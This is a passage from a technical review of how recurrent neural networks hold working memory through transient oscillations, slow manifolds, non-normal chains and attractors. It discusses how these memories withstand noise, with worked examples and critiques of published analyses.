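| 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.266 | 0.615 | 0.35 |
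| 70 | 0.380 | 0.758 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.833 | 0.974 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.99946 | 0.99993 | 0.0005 |

After a delay of 30, the two amplitudes are about 0.27 and 0.61, which are easy to distinguish. By time 500, both oscillations are nearly at full size and their amplitudes differ by only about 0.0005, so even slight noise would make them impossible to tell apart.

In a memory like this, "slow decay" means that the difference between trajectories shrinks slowly, not that the oscillation does. Unlike in the linear two-unit system, the activity is strongest when the memory is gone.

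The difference in r even grows for the first 70 or so units of time, because the larger oscillation initially grows faster. A change of variable removes this complication. If s = 1/r² − 1, then

ds/dt = −2εs

so s shrinks at the same rate from the start, as does any difference in s. The two starting values are 24 and 3, and the gap between them halves about every 35 units of time.

If ε were zero, the state would circle forever at whatever amplitude the signal had left. The possible amplitudes would form a continuous set of neutral positions, as fragile as a line attractor. With ε at 0.01, only one circle remains closed, but an amplitude between 0 and 1 changes by at most 0.0039 per unit of time, or about 0.12 over a delay of 30. The slow manifolds of Ságodi and colleagues also provide a useful memory because the state drifts slowly, although in Ichikawa and Kaneko's networks it rotates as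 it drifts.

The example can also show how the amplitude comes to order the frequencies only during the delay. Suppose the state has a third variable y that decays quickly, with dy/dt = −0.5y. Suppose also that the high frequency leaves the state at r = 0.2 and y = 1, and the low frequency leaves it at r = 0.5 and y = 0.1. The norm of the state is at first 1.02 for the high frequency and 0.51 for the low. After 30 units of time, y has practically vanished and the norms are 0.27 and 0.61, so the low frequency now has the larger norm.

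During a silent delay without noise, the state at the end depends entirely on the state at the beginning, so the state must have carried information about the first frequency throughout. Something similar may happen in the trained networks, where the norm combines all 256 activities and can hide an orderly slow component behind others that soon disappear.

### From two dimensions to 256

This separation into a steadily advancing angle and shrinking differences isn't peculiar to the example. Pérez-Cervera, M-Seara and Huguet (2020), in *Global phase-amplitude description of oscillatory dynamics via the parameterization method*, describe the states around a stable limit cycle using one phase and several amplitudes. The phase advances at a constant speed, and each amplitude σ shrinks at its own fixed rate λ:

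σ(t) = σ(0) e^(λt), with λ < 0

These amplitudes measure how far the state is from the limit cycle, so they are zero on the cycle, where r is 1 in the example. The variable s is one of them. A network of 256 units would have one phase and 255 amplitudes. The simple form above assumes real, distinct rates, but the theory extends to complex rates.

Kuramoto and Nakao note that the amplitude that shrinks most slowly soon dominates the approach to the cycle. If all the other amplitudes are zero, the state lies on a two-dimensional slow manifold whose coordinates are the phase and that slowest amplitude. *Phase-amplitude reduction of transient dynamics far from attractors for limit-cycling systems* (Shirasaka, Kurebayashi and Nakao, 2017) shows that this description can hold throughout the basin of attraction. It therefore covers the part of the transient that holds the memory, as well as the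 region near the limit cycle, where the stored differences are already small.

Ichikawa and Kaneko did not calculate these rates, but they observed the network's state move quickly onto a low-dimensional surface and then slowly approach the limit cycle along it. One slow rate and many fast ones would explain this behavior.

The motion in their networks is less regular than in the example. They searched for states where the speed |dx/dt| is at a local minimum and found an exact fixed point only in the centre of the limit cycle. They also found a few slow points, where the activity slowed down as the trajectory passed. The Jacobian at each slow point had one growing direction, and most of the others were decaying, so trajectories arrived from many directions and left along one.

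The slowing also appears in individual units. When the researchers sorted the units by when each was most active, they saw a wave of activity travel through the network more and more slowly during the delay. Part of the memory's duration may therefore come from the network's state lingering near slow points, not only from a small, uniform drift in amplitude.

### Where the phase goes

Ichikawa and Kaneko argue that an amplitude code helps the network discard the first signal's starting phase, which is irrelevant to the answer. To test this, they gave a network first signals with frequencies of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 and phases across half a cycle. At the end of the delay, signals with the same frequency but different phases left the network's state at different points on a loop of the same radius.

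This result shows that the amplitude is largely independent of the phase. The phase information is kept in the angle, where it can still affect the position of the state. If it were lost, all signals with the same frequency would lead to the same state.

Without noise, the useful difference in amplitude fades over time, but the irrelevant difference in phase probably persists because a limit cycle preserves phase differences.

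In principle, a researcher could recover the starting phase from the angle at the end of a delay of known length. This would also require the first frequency, which affects where the state joins the loop but can be read from the amplitude. If the network sent several starting phases to the same angle, however, the information needed to tell them apart would be lost. An angle can serve as a memory if the task requires one, as in the phase-locked networks of Pals and colleagues.

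The angle is irrelevant to the frequency comparison, but it must not interfere with it. Pérez-Cervera and colleagues describe how a brief pulse changes an oscillator's phase and amplitudes by amounts that depend on where in the cycle the pulse arrives. The initial effect of the second signal therefore probably depends on the angle as well as the stored amplitude. The second signal lasts 15 units of time, which may be long enough for the angle's influence to even out. The high accuracy suggests that it does, at least when the frequencies are well separated.

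The limit cycle may not completely erase the frequency, because the state's angle on the loop can also depend on it. If every first signal began at the same phase, the frequency could still affect the angle after the amplitudes had become equal. With random starting phases, many combinations of frequency and phase lead to the same angle, so the angle alone doesn't identify the frequency.

### How long the memory lasts

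To estimate how long the trajectories take to reach their shared limit cycle, Ichikawa and Kaneko left out the second signal and compared each state with the state one period later:

ℓ(t) = |x(t) − x(t + T_L)|

Here T_L is the period of the limit cycle. A state on the cycle returns to the same place after one period, so ℓ is zero. A trajectory counted as converged once ℓ first fell to 0.05. This took roughly 540 units of time, averaged over 100 trajectories with different first frequencies. That is about 12 times the 45 units from the start of the trial to the end of the delay, and about 18 times the delay itself.

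This measure may underestimate the convergence time, because ℓ depends on how much the state changes in one turn, which can be small even when a very slow trajectory is still far from the limit cycle. In the worked example, with a period of 12.6, the amplitude always changes by less than 0.05 in one turn, so a threshold of 0.05 would count even the starting state as converged. The threshold is stricter for a network whose norm combines 256 activities, but the same bias applies.

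The network may stop giving correct answers long before its trajectories converge. Its weights are fixed after training, so it responds correctly to the second signal only if the amplitudes are close to those it had at the end of the training delays. In the example, an amplitude that starts at 0.2 reaches 0.49 after 100 units of time, while one that starts at about 0.38 reaches 0.49 after only 30. After a delay of 100, a network trained on delays near 30 would therefore respond as if the first frequency had been lower than it was, even though the amplitudes for different frequencies were still far apart.

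Varying the delay during training makes the network somewhat tolerant of such errors. In the example, the smaller amplitude changes only from 0.25 to 0.28 between delays of 25 and 35, while the larger one is about 0.6. A slower drift widens the range of delays over which the same response works. Ichikawa and Kaneko estimate that the states take 540 time units to become alike, but accuracy at intermediate delays would measure more directly how long the network can use its memory.

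The convergence time also increased with training. The researchers compared the network after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 rounds of weight changes. It was already accurate before round 1,000, but its accuracy kept rising along with the convergence time. At all three points, convergence took much longer than the delay. The researchers suggest that the length of the transient is related to performance, which is plausible, since slower convergence would keep the amplitudes apart. But comparing three points in training can't show that the longer transient caused the improvement, because other features of the network were changing at the same time.

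### Longer delays, other signals and other networks

The amplitude code also appears at a delay longer than 30. When Ichikawa and Kaneko trained a network with delays between 75 and 105 and tested it at 90, the state again oscillated, and its norm at the end of the delay varied consistently with the first frequency.

They also changed what the network had to compare. In the velocity task, each signal is a noisy ramp,

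u(t) = at + b + noise

and the network must indicate which signal has the greater slope a. In the noise-variance task, both signals are sine waves of the same frequency, and the network must indicate which one has the more variable noise. In each case the activity oscillated during the delay and eventually approached a limit cycle. The velocity result is especially informative, because a ramp does not oscillate. The oscillation during the delay therefore can't be just an echo of an oscillating input.

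The evidence for an amplitude code is less direct in these two tasks, however, because the researchers replaced the norm |x| with |x − x₀|, where x₀ is the state that follows a chosen baseline signal. The baseline was a slope of −0.15 in the velocity task and a signal without noise in the noise task. This distance increased or decreased consistently with the quantity that the network had to remember, so the state held that quantity in an orderly form. But two states can also be far apart because they are at different angles on loops of the same size, so the distance between them doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in amplitude.

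Two other networks had more realistic connections. In one, each unit was either excitatory or inhibitory, so all its outgoing connections had the same sign. The stated ratio of excitatory to inhibitory units was 4 to 1, but the formula in the paper makes 180 of the 256 units excitatory, or about 2.4 to 1. In the other network, only about 20 per cent of the connections had nonzero weights, and training could change which connections these were as well as their strength. Both networks learned the frequency task, and their norm at the end of the delay varied consistently with the first frequency.

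This kind of memory may not require a limit cycle. In their 2020 draft, Ichikawa and Kaneko also replaced tanh with the ReLU function, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The oscillations then approached a fixed point instead of a limit cycle, but their amplitude still held the information during the delay. If the same holds in other networks, we can learn little from the final attractor about how a network holds a memory before reaching it.

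Whether the quantity is continuous does seem to matter. When the first frequency could take only a few set values, training produced fixed points instead of transient oscillations. The researchers found no line attractors in the networks that had to store a continuous frequency, although these networks' slow manifold also relies on a direction in which the state changes very little during a trial.

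The oscillation could easily go unnoticed in brain recordings. In the trained networks, the average activity of all the units was almost constant, and the oscillation was clear only along suitable principal components. Ichikawa and Kaneko note that steady average activity in an experiment is therefore compatible with this kind of memory, but whether brains use it is still unknown.

These variations make it less likely that the amplitude code depends on one particular signal or type of connection. They provide less evidence about how often training produces the code, because Ichikawa and Kaneko show one set of results for each variation and do not compare many independently trained networks. In their study of short-term memory mechanisms, Kurtkaya and colleagues trained about 80,000 networks, though on different tasks.

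### Does the network use the amplitude?

The evidence for the amplitude code is mainly correlational. The first frequency determines the amplitude at the end of the delay, and the response to the second signal varies with that amplitude. But changing the first frequency can also change other features of the state. In a network of tanh units, for example, a larger oscillation pushes the units further into saturation, which weakens their effective connections and may alter the speed or shape of the oscillation. The response could depend on one of these features rather than on the amplitude.

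Ichikawa and Kaneko disturbed the state during the delay when they studied noise, but they did so randomly, without setting the amplitude to a chosen value. A direct test would move the state from a small loop to a larger one at the same angle, just before a second signal of intermediate frequency. If the network uses the amplitude, it should respond as though the first frequency had been low, and its answer should change from the first signal to the second. Changing only the angle should not affect the answer.

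## How a transient memory withstands noise

*The effects of the post-delay epochs on working memory error reduction* explains that when noise moves neural activity slightly away from an attractor, the dynamics bring it back. A transient seems to lack this protection because it has no fixed point to return to. If noise pushes the state onto a neighbouring path, the state might continue along that path instead.

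Ichikawa and Kaneko say that the network's state can return to its path after noise disturbs it, even though it never returns to the same place. They compare this with homeorhesis in biology, in which a developing organism resumes its normal course of growth after a disturbance.

### Which pushes matter

In the worked example of an amplitude code, the amplitude r grows slowly towards 1, the angle θ advances steadily, and a third variable, y, decays at a rate of 0.5. If the delay starts with r at 0.5 and noise immediately moves the state by 0.05, the effect depends on the direction of the movement.

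| Direction of the push | State after a delay of 30 | Effect on the stored frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Along the loop | Amplitude 0.615, as without the push; angle 0.1 radians ahead | None |
| Outwards | Amplitude 0.664 instead of 0.615 | Appears lower than it was |
| Along y | Practically the same as without the push | None |

The push along the loop puts the state about 0.2 units of time ahead from then on, but this doesn't affect the memory, which is held in the amplitude. The push along y would change the response to the second signal if it lasted, but it fades long before the delay ends.

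The outward push, by contrast, changes the amplitude and hardly fades. The amplitude drifts slowly, which preserves both the differences between frequencies and any errors. A force that quickly corrected the amplitude would draw the amplitudes for different frequencies together and erase the memory. Under continuous noise, the amplitude therefore wanders much as a stored value does along a line attractor. With noise of strength 0.01 in the example, the typical error after a delay of 30 is about 0.06, while the amplitudes for the high and low frequencies are 0.35 apart.

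The objection therefore still partly holds. The network can tolerate perturbations along the path and damp most perturbations off it, but it can't damp errors in the stored quantity itself.

In a large network, damping may be enough to protect the memory. If noise displaces each of 256 units independently by a typical amount σ, the state moves about 16σ in total, but only about σ in any one direction. One direction changes the oscillation's phase and another changes its amplitude. The other 254 contain more than 99 per cent of the squared displacement, and damping can remove all of that share. This calculation treats the directions as perpendicular. If they aren't, a push in one of the 254 can, as it decays, leave a lasting error in the amplitude.

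Timing errors are harmless here only because the task doesn't depend on the phase. In *Working Memory Requires a Combination of Transient and Attractor-Dominated Dynamics*, Nachstedt and Tetzlaff (2017) studied the N-back task, which requires remembering the last N stimuli. When the stimuli arrived at more variable times, the trajectories in purely transient networks began to overlap, which made the stored information hard to read out. Networks that also had attractors could stay in one until the next stimulus arrived. The disturbance was irregular input rather than noise in the units, but the result shows that a memory held in a moving state can depend on good timing.

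### Training with and without noise

Ichikawa and Kaneko tested whether training can make the amplitude code robust by adding random noise to every unit throughout the trial. They trained networks at a noise level of either 0 or 0.04, then measured their accuracy on the frequency-comparison task at a range of noise levels.

Ichikawa and Kaneko also added a penalty on total activity to the training loss, calculated as the sum of x_i² over all units and times. Without it, training could have made the networks robust simply by increasing their activity. A unit whose activity is 2, for example, is so saturated that it passes on only 7 per cent of a small disturbance. They considered this kind of robustness trivial and wanted to know whether the dynamics could resist noise in some other way. The penalty discourages large activity but doesn't make it equal in the two kinds of network. Comparing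 the networks' typical activity would show how much saturation still contributes to their robustness.

The networks trained without noise lost accuracy as the test noise increased. The networks trained at a noise level of 0.04 lost much less, even when the test noise was somewhat higher than in training.

Accuracy alone can't establish that the memory itself was more robust, because the noise also affected the response to each signal. A network could also gain accuracy by spreading the stored amplitudes farther apart, without damping the noise. And a network can judge most well-separated pairs from the second frequency alone, so a small drop in accuracy might accompany a larger loss of memory.

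### A single push during the delay

The researchers next isolated the delay. They switched off the noise, ran a trial until some moment between the two signals, and added an independent random number to each unit's activity. They then let the network continue and compared its path with that of the undisturbed trial.

The distance between the two paths hardly depended on whether the network had trained with noise. This is surprising, given the difference in accuracy. Ichikawa and Kaneko explain that much of the distance may come from a shift along the path, which doesn't affect the memory.

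The worked example supports this explanation. The harmless push along the loop initially moves the state 0.05 from the undisturbed one. After 30 units of time the distance is 0.06, because the same angle spans a wider gap on a larger loop. After the harmful outward push, the distance is 0.05 at both the start and the end, so the harmless push leaves the state slightly farther from the undisturbed one.

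To see how the disturbed states spread out, Ichikawa and Kaneko applied many random pushes and used principal component analysis to calculate how much of the variance among the resulting states lay in the first ten components. A random push affects all 256 dimensions, so if the states differed only because of the pushes, any ten directions would at first contain about 4 per cent of the variance. The share in the first ten components rose with time, and it rose further in the network trained with noise. In that network, fewer components were also needed to account for 90 per cent of the variance.

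These results are good evidence that training with noise made the network damp more kinds of disturbance. But if the total distance was about the same in both networks and spanned fewer dimensions in the one trained with noise, the displacement within those dimensions must have been larger. For instance, the network trained without noise might spread its displacement over 100 directions, while the one trained with noise has nearly all of it in two.

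Ichikawa and Kaneko interpret the remaining displacement as mainly along the path. If they are right, the network trained with noise makes larger timing errors but keeps its memory intact. But principal components are only the directions in which the states vary most, and one of them could be the amplitude. Measuring the change in amplitude at the end of the delay after each push would settle the question. Their explanation predicts a smaller change in the network trained with noise, regardless of how the angle changes.

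### The averaged Jacobian

To explain the damping, Ichikawa and Kaneko also estimated how small displacements would change along the trajectory. They averaged their version of the Jacobian, which omits the leak, over the delay, then computed the eigenvalues of the average's matrix exponential for 50 input signals. The network trained with noise had more eigenvalues with negative real parts and fewer with positive ones. They concluded that its dynamics compressed disturbances in many directions.

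There are two problems with this analysis as described. One is the missing leak, and the other is that the sign of the real part is the wrong test for eigenvalues of a matrix exponential. If the averaged matrix has an eigenvalue a + ib, then

rate of growth or decay = a − 1

eigenvalue of the exponential = e^a (cos b + i sin b)

The displacement shrinks if a is less than 1. The sign of the exponential's real part, however, depends only on cos b, which describes how far the displacement rotates in one unit of time. Three invented eigenvalues illustrate the difference:

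| Eigenvalue of the averaged matrix | Change in the displacement per unit of time | Real part after taking the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Shrinks to 61 per cent | 1.65 |
| −1 | Shrinks to 14 per cent | 0.37 |
| 1.2 + 2i | Grows to 122 per cent | −1.38 |

The only displacement that grows has the only negative number in the last column. Including the leak would divide every number in that column by e, about 2.72, without changing its sign. A displacement decays if its eigenvalue in the exponential has a magnitude below e, or below 1 if the calculation includes the leak.

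The description is ambiguous, and the plot may instead show the eigenvalues of the averaged matrix before the exponential is taken. A negative real part would then mean that a displacement decays faster than the activity of an unconnected unit. A shift towards negative values would support the conclusion about compression, even though the boundary between growth and decay is at 1 rather than 0.

Even with these corrections, the eigenvalues of an average could be misleading. The Jacobian changes as the state moves, and the effect of one matrix followed by another generally differs from the effect of their average. Eigenvalues also describe only the eventual fate of a displacement under fixed dynamics. Consider two units:

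dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂

Both eigenvalues are −1, yet a push of size 1 to the second unit drives the first to about 3.7 before both activities decay. Bondanelli and Ostojic (2020), in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, distinguish linear networks that amplify certain inputs in this way from those whose responses are all weak and decaying. A safer calculation would track small displacements through the delay by applying each step's Jacobian in turn, then measure how much each displacement had grown or shrunk by the end.

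The main evidence for damping therefore comes from the random pushes, after which the researchers saw the disturbed states collapse towards fewer dimensions. This observation doesn't depend on the Jacobian. The eigenvalue plot adds little evidence until someone repeats the analysis with the leak included and a proper measure of contraction.

Damping may also explain results from another kind of network. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, error on two memory tasks rose gradually as noise in the hidden state increased from 0 to 0.3. Networks with 256 units made smaller errors than those with 64 or 128, which is expected if most of the noise in a large network falls in directions that the dynamics damp. The paper attributes the gradual rise in error to the damping of noise that pushes the state off the slow manifold, though the error curves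 alone don't establish the cause.

### Networks that forget but tolerate more noise

Ichikawa and Kaneko compared transient memories only with each other. Ghazizadeh and Ching compared them with memories held at fixed points, using their 1,524 networks of 1,000 units each. In each trial, a network received two fluctuating stimuli, each derived from images of a handwritten 0 or 1 and followed by a delay. The network then had to report the sum of the two digits, so it needed to remember the first digit until the second stimulus arrived.

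Ghazizadeh and Ching found four mechanisms, including one they call *direct*, which has a fixed point for each item, and one they call *indirect*, which holds the memory on a slow manifold leading to an unrelated fixed point. The limit-cycle networks also held the memory on a slow manifold, not in the cycle itself.

One direct network had four stable fixed points and, in a typical trial, used one for the memory and another for the answer. An indirect network had a single fixed point that represented neither the memory nor the answer. Near this point, many eigenvalues had real parts close to zero, so the state approached it slowly. The direct network's eigenvalues were farther from zero, so its state settled quickly. Direct networks also had many more saturated units.

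Unlike the direct mechanism, the indirect one fails when the delay is too long. The indirect networks handled delays up to twice as long as those used in training, but their errors gradually increased beyond that. Even this doubled delay was fairly short, at about 10 times as long as an unconnected unit takes to decay to 37 per cent, compared with 30 times in Ichikawa and Kaneko's standard test.

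Ghazizadeh and Ching added random fluctuations to the first stimulus and measured the squared error of the network's output at the end of the trial. The indirect and limit-cycle networks were highly robust to noise with less variance than the stimulus, and could tolerate noise with more than ten times its variance. The direct networks failed almost completely under modest noise.

The researchers found the reason by following individual trajectories. In a direct network, the noisy stimulus could carry the state into the basin of the wrong fixed point, and the dynamics then pulled it the rest of the way to that point. Noise also pushed the state of an indirect network off its correct path, but there was no competing attractor to capture it.

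A pair of single units shows how the same stability that protects a stored item can make it harder to store the right one. The first unit is the self-exciting one with attractors at 1.92 and −1.92:

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + u

The second unit almost cancels its own leak and has no attractor except zero:

dx/dt = −0.02x + u

Suppose that both units start at zero and must store the sign of u, which is a steady 0.01 plus white noise of strength 0.01 and lasts 10 units of time. Near zero, the first unit amplifies any displacement by a factor of 2.7 per unit of time, so the earliest fluctuations largely determine which basin it enters. It enters the wrong one in about 8 per cent of trials. The second unit weights all parts of the input nearly equally, so the fluctuations tend to cancel, and it has the wrong sign in fewer than 0.1 per cent of trials.

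If the noise continues through a silent delay of 30, the first unit's attractor protects its stored value, so its error rate stays at about 8 per cent. The second unit's stored value shrinks while noise accumulates, so its error rate rises to about 13 per cent. Which memory is more robust therefore depends on when the noise occurs.

Ghazizadeh and Ching's result doesn't contradict the usual account of attractors, because they applied noise to the first stimulus, when the network was still forming its memory, and not to the units during the delay, when a fixed point offers the most protection. Their networks also had to integrate a stimulus that already fluctuated, which gave early errors time to build up. A network could in principle collect the evidence slowly and then settle at a fixed point, gaining protection at both stages.

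The comparison has other limits. The correct outputs for the three sums were 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so a direct network that settled at a wrong answer had a squared error of at least 0.25. An output that missed by 0.3 could also be closer to a wrong answer, but its squared error would be only 0.09. Squared error may therefore understate how often the indirect networks would have chosen the wrong sum. The groups also differed in their initial weights. Strong feedback made the direct mechanism more likely, and it could itself affect how a network responds to noise. Still, it would be surprising if these differences alone explained why one group tolerated noise with ten times the stimulus variance while the other failed after a modest disturbance.

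Neither experiment compares a nonlinear network's transient memory with a fixed-point memory under noise in the units during the delay. Ritter and Chadwick (2026) studied linear networks in *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics* and found that attractor networks quickly lost the signal under continuous noise while rotating networks preserved it, although the journal judged the evidence incomplete. But transient activity isn't always an advantage. In Qian and Pehlevan's linear networks, the solutions that kept activity lowest, by briefly amplifying the stored signal around the time of the readout, were the most sensitive to noise.

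## Rotation and feedforward chains in linear networks

Removing tanh from the network equation makes it possible to calculate how much activity a moving memory needs and how much noise it accumulates. In the resulting linear network, doubling the input doubles the response, and the responses to signal and noise add. A linear network can have a line attractor but not two separate point attractors.

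### A chain hidden in recurrent weights

Suppose that unit 1 excites unit 2, unit 2 excites unit 3, and so on, always with strength k and with no connections back:

dx₁/dt = −x₁

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + k xᵢ₋₁

If a pulse sets x₁ to 1 at time 0, the later activity of unit i is

xᵢ(t) = (kt)^(i−1) e^(−t) / (i−1)!

Unit i is most active at time i − 1, so the pulse reaches unit 31 at time 30. This is much longer than the memory of about one unit of time expected from the eigenvalues, which are all −1. With k = 1, the activity at unit 31 peaks at only 0.07 because the pulse spreads over neighbouring units as it travels. Raising k to 1.09 brings the peak to nearly 1.

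A readout can also turn this moving activity into a constant output. With k = 1 and 50 units, the sum of all the activities is still 0.9995 at time 30, but it drops to about half by time 50 as the pulse runs off the end of the chain.

If k is 0.99 instead, the sum decays with a time constant of 100, as the two-unit line attractor does when its connections are 1 per cent too weak. In the chain, however, which units are active depends on how much time has passed, so the readout can compensate for the decay by giving later units more weight.

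In *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009), Goldman shows that recurrent networks can work in the same feedforward way. Two units are enough for an example:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 5(x₁ − x₂)

Unit 1 excites both units and unit 2 inhibits both, so the wiring is full of loops. The sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂ follow much simpler equations:

ds/dt = −s + 10d

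dd/dt = −d

The difference drives the sum, but the sum has no effect on the difference. This is a chain with two links, each a pattern of activity across both units. A network of N units can contain a chain of N mutually perpendicular patterns, with every unit taking part in every pattern. Goldman's networks reproduced some of the time-varying activity recorded during working-memory tasks, which attractor models based on feedback do not easily reproduce.

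### Growth before decay

Under the equations for s and d, a push can grow to 3.7 times its size before it decays because the network is *non-normal*, meaning its modes are not perpendicular. Two large components along nearly opposite modes can almost cancel, leaving a small state. If one then decays faster than the other, they cancel less and the state grows for a while.

Bondanelli and Ostojic give an exact test for such growth. If W is the matrix of connection strengths and W_S = (W + Wᵀ)/2 is its symmetric part, then the distance |x| from rest changes at the relative rate

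(1/|x|) d|x|/dt = xᵀ(W_S − I)x / |x|²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged. Some states grow at first if the largest eigenvalue of W_S is above 1. Whether they eventually decay depends on the eigenvalues of W itself. In the two-unit network, both eigenvalues of W are 0, so all activity eventually decays. The eigenvalues of W_S are 5 and −5, so a push to the first unit alone initially grows at a rate of 4. In a network with perpendicular modes the two tests agree, and activity that will eventually decay must shrink from the start.

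Non-normality alone doesn't guarantee growth. If the weights are random with mean 0 and variance g²/N, a large network is non-normal for any g and stable for g below 1. It amplifies some inputs only if g is above about 0.71.

Amplification can protect a signal from noise that enters after it. In a chain that works in discrete steps, each unit passes its activity to the next at every step, multiplied by a gain α, and every unit receives independent noise of variance 1. After n steps, a signal that started at 1 has size αⁿ, and the noise has variance 1 + α² + … + α²ⁿ. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared signal divided by this variance. After 30 steps, it is 0.0003 for a gain of 0.9, 0.03 for a gain of 1, and 0.75 for a gain of 2. With a gain of 2, it stays at about 0.75 however long the chain is, because most of the noise enters after the signal and is amplified fewer times.

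According to slides from a talk by Ganguli, the chain's total memory stays bounded when the gain is below 1, grows with log N when the gain is exactly 1, and grows in proportion to N when the gain is above 1.

The drawback is that real units would soon saturate, since a gain of 2 makes the signal grow about a billionfold in 30 steps. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, show that saturation limits memory capacity to the order of √N, where N is the number of units. Chains can reach this limit by fanning out, so that each stage spreads the signal over more units than the last. Networks whose units correct errors as the signal travels can do better. *Nearly extensive sequential memory lifetime achieved by coupled nonlinear neurons* (2012) describes one with a memory lifetime of order N/log N. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 units would hold a memory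 for about 100 steps under √N scaling and about 1,100 under N/log N.

### How little activity can recall a number?

In Qian and Pehlevan's recall task, the output must reproduce a pulse of size z after a delay τ. With b for the input weights and c for the readout weights, the network is

dx/dt = −x + Wx + b u(t)

y = cᵀx

The pulse moves the state from rest to bz. The input is then zero, and the state changes at the rate (−I + W)x. The solution is an exponential, as for a single decaying quantity, but with a matrix in the exponent:

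x(t) = exp((−I + W)t) b z

The readout at time τ is therefore cᵀ exp((−I + W)τ) b z. It must equal z for every z, which requires

cᵀ exp((−I + W)τ) b = 1

This single equation has many solutions, since W alone has 2,500 entries in a network of 50 units. Qian and Pehlevan compare the solutions by the size of their weights and the amount of activity they use. They fix the length of c at 1, because otherwise shrinking the input and magnifying the readout could make the activity arbitrarily small.

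If only the weights matter and the delay is at least 1, the best solution uses one slow mode, with connection matrix W = αccᵀ and α just below 1. The input sets up a pattern of activity that nearly cancels its own leak, and the readout measures the same pattern. This solution is practically a line attractor. The squares of the entries of W and b add up to about 2, however long the delay.

The activity cost is the squared length of the state added up over all time:

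E = ∫ |x(t)|² dt, for a pulse of size 1

A mode that never decays makes E infinite. For a single mode, E is lowest when the time constant is 2τ, which gives E = eτ, or about 82 for a delay of τ = 30. No network with perpendicular modes can achieve a lower E, whatever its size.

A non-normal network can do much better by staying almost silent until just before time τ, producing a brief burst along the readout direction and falling silent again. The number of units limits how brief the burst can be, and Qian and Pehlevan prove that

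E ≥ τ/N

In their proof, the efficiency of a readout direction is 1 divided by the least activity needed to produce a unit output along it. Summed over N perpendicular directions and all delays, the efficiencies equal exactly N. Efficiency never increases with delay, so the total at delay τ is at most N/τ. No single direction can exceed this total, so each needs activity of at least τ/N to produce a unit output.

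A long chain with strong amplification comes within a constant factor of the bound, at about πτ/N. The table below gives the figures for a delay of 30. Its two middle rows are approximations that work best for large networks.

| Network | Activity with 10 units | Activity with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, τ/N | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Stretched oscillation, about 2.3τ/N | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| Amplifying chain, about πτ/N | 9.4 | 0.94 |
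| Best network with perpendicular modes, eτ | 82 | 82 |

Each link of the best chain decays at a rate of N/τ. With 10 units, this is slower than the ordinary leak, so each link must excite itself, while with 100 units it is faster, so each link must inhibit itself. The input pulse must also enter at several points along the chain, in proportions that sharpen the final burst. If it entered only at the start, the activity with 100 units would be at least 5.3 instead of 0.94.

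The reduction in activity requires large weights. The squared entries of W add up to more than 5 in the chain of 10 and more than 1,600 in the chain of 100. If both activity and weights must be kept small, the best chain has an intermediate length. By a rough calculation, this length grows with the delay as τ^(3/4).

The oscillating network in the table consists of pairs of units that rotate at different frequencies, all multiples of the same base frequency. The readout adds up their waves, which reinforce one another at time τ and largely cancel at other times, although every pair stays active throughout. If the pairs are independent, the modes are perpendicular and the activity is still eτ.

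Qian and Pehlevan then shrink the activity in all other directions relative to the readout direction and adjust the connections to keep the output the same. This makes the modes non-normal and lowers the required activity to about 2.3τ/N. Rotation alone therefore does not reduce the required activity.

### Quiet directions and noise

The directions with the most activity are not always those that control the output. In the two-unit network, with s as the readout and a delay of 1, an initial difference of 0.27 produces a sum of 1 at the end of the delay. The sum accounts for 98 per cent of the squared activity over the whole response. Yet a small push to the difference at the start of the delay changes the output ten times as much as an equal push to the sum. Principal component analysis would rank the sum first and might lead a researcher to discard the difference as noise.

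Qian and Pehlevan found the same mismatch in networks they optimised for low activity. As they put more emphasis on low activity, the connections involved more patterns, but most of the variance remained in a few directions.

The mismatch may help explain recordings from a premotor area in mice, where directions with little variance can strongly affect the animal's choice. Qian and Pehlevan trained nonlinear networks of 128 units to reproduce a one-dimensional summary of these recordings, then pushed the networks' state during the delay. The more the training favoured low activity over small weights, the more often a push along a low-variance direction reversed the choice. Networks trained with an intermediate emphasis best predicted the response period, which they had not been trained on.

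A state that small pushes can easily steer is also easy for noise to steer. Let q(t) list how much the final output changes with a small push to each unit at time t. Because the network is linear, multiplying each unit's activity by its entry in q(t) and adding up the products gives the final output that the present state will produce. For a pulse of size 1, this output is 1 at every moment of the delay:

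q(t)ᵀx(t) = 1

The length of q must therefore be at least 1/|x|. Halving the activity at least doubles the sensitivity. If every unit receives white noise of strength σ, the variance of the output is σ² times the integral of |q|² over the delay. Writing E_q for the integral of |q|² over all time, Qian and Pehlevan obtain

E × E_q ≥ τ²

With σ = 0.01 and a delay of 30, a line attractor that holds the state at size 1 gives a typical output error of 0.05. If the state instead has size 0.1 throughout the delay, the error is at least 0.5, half the signal. In the amplifying chain, sensitivity to noise grows exponentially with the number of links. A penalty on sensitivity prevents such extremes, and the best networks then keep their activity at a moderate, roughly constant level during the delay.

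The exact bound doesn't apply to nonlinear networks, but a similar trade-off appeared when Qian and Pehlevan trained tanh networks to store one of two stimuli. Networks with small weights stored the stimuli at two stable fixed points. When the penalty on activity was strong enough, these fixed points disappeared, the memory became a transient trajectory, and noise caused larger errors.

### Networks optimised to beat noise

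Ritter and Chadwick reached a seemingly opposite result. They presented linear networks with one of two stimuli, added noise to every unit, and asked how well the best possible decoder could tell the stimuli apart after a delay. They measured this with the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = mᵀ Σ⁻¹ m

Here m is the difference between the average states that the two stimuli produce, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. In one dimension, this is the squared difference divided by the variance. The decoder may use any weights, so it can favour directions in which the average states differ and the noise is small. Ritter and Chadwick adjusted the connections to improve this ratio, with or without a penalty on total activity.

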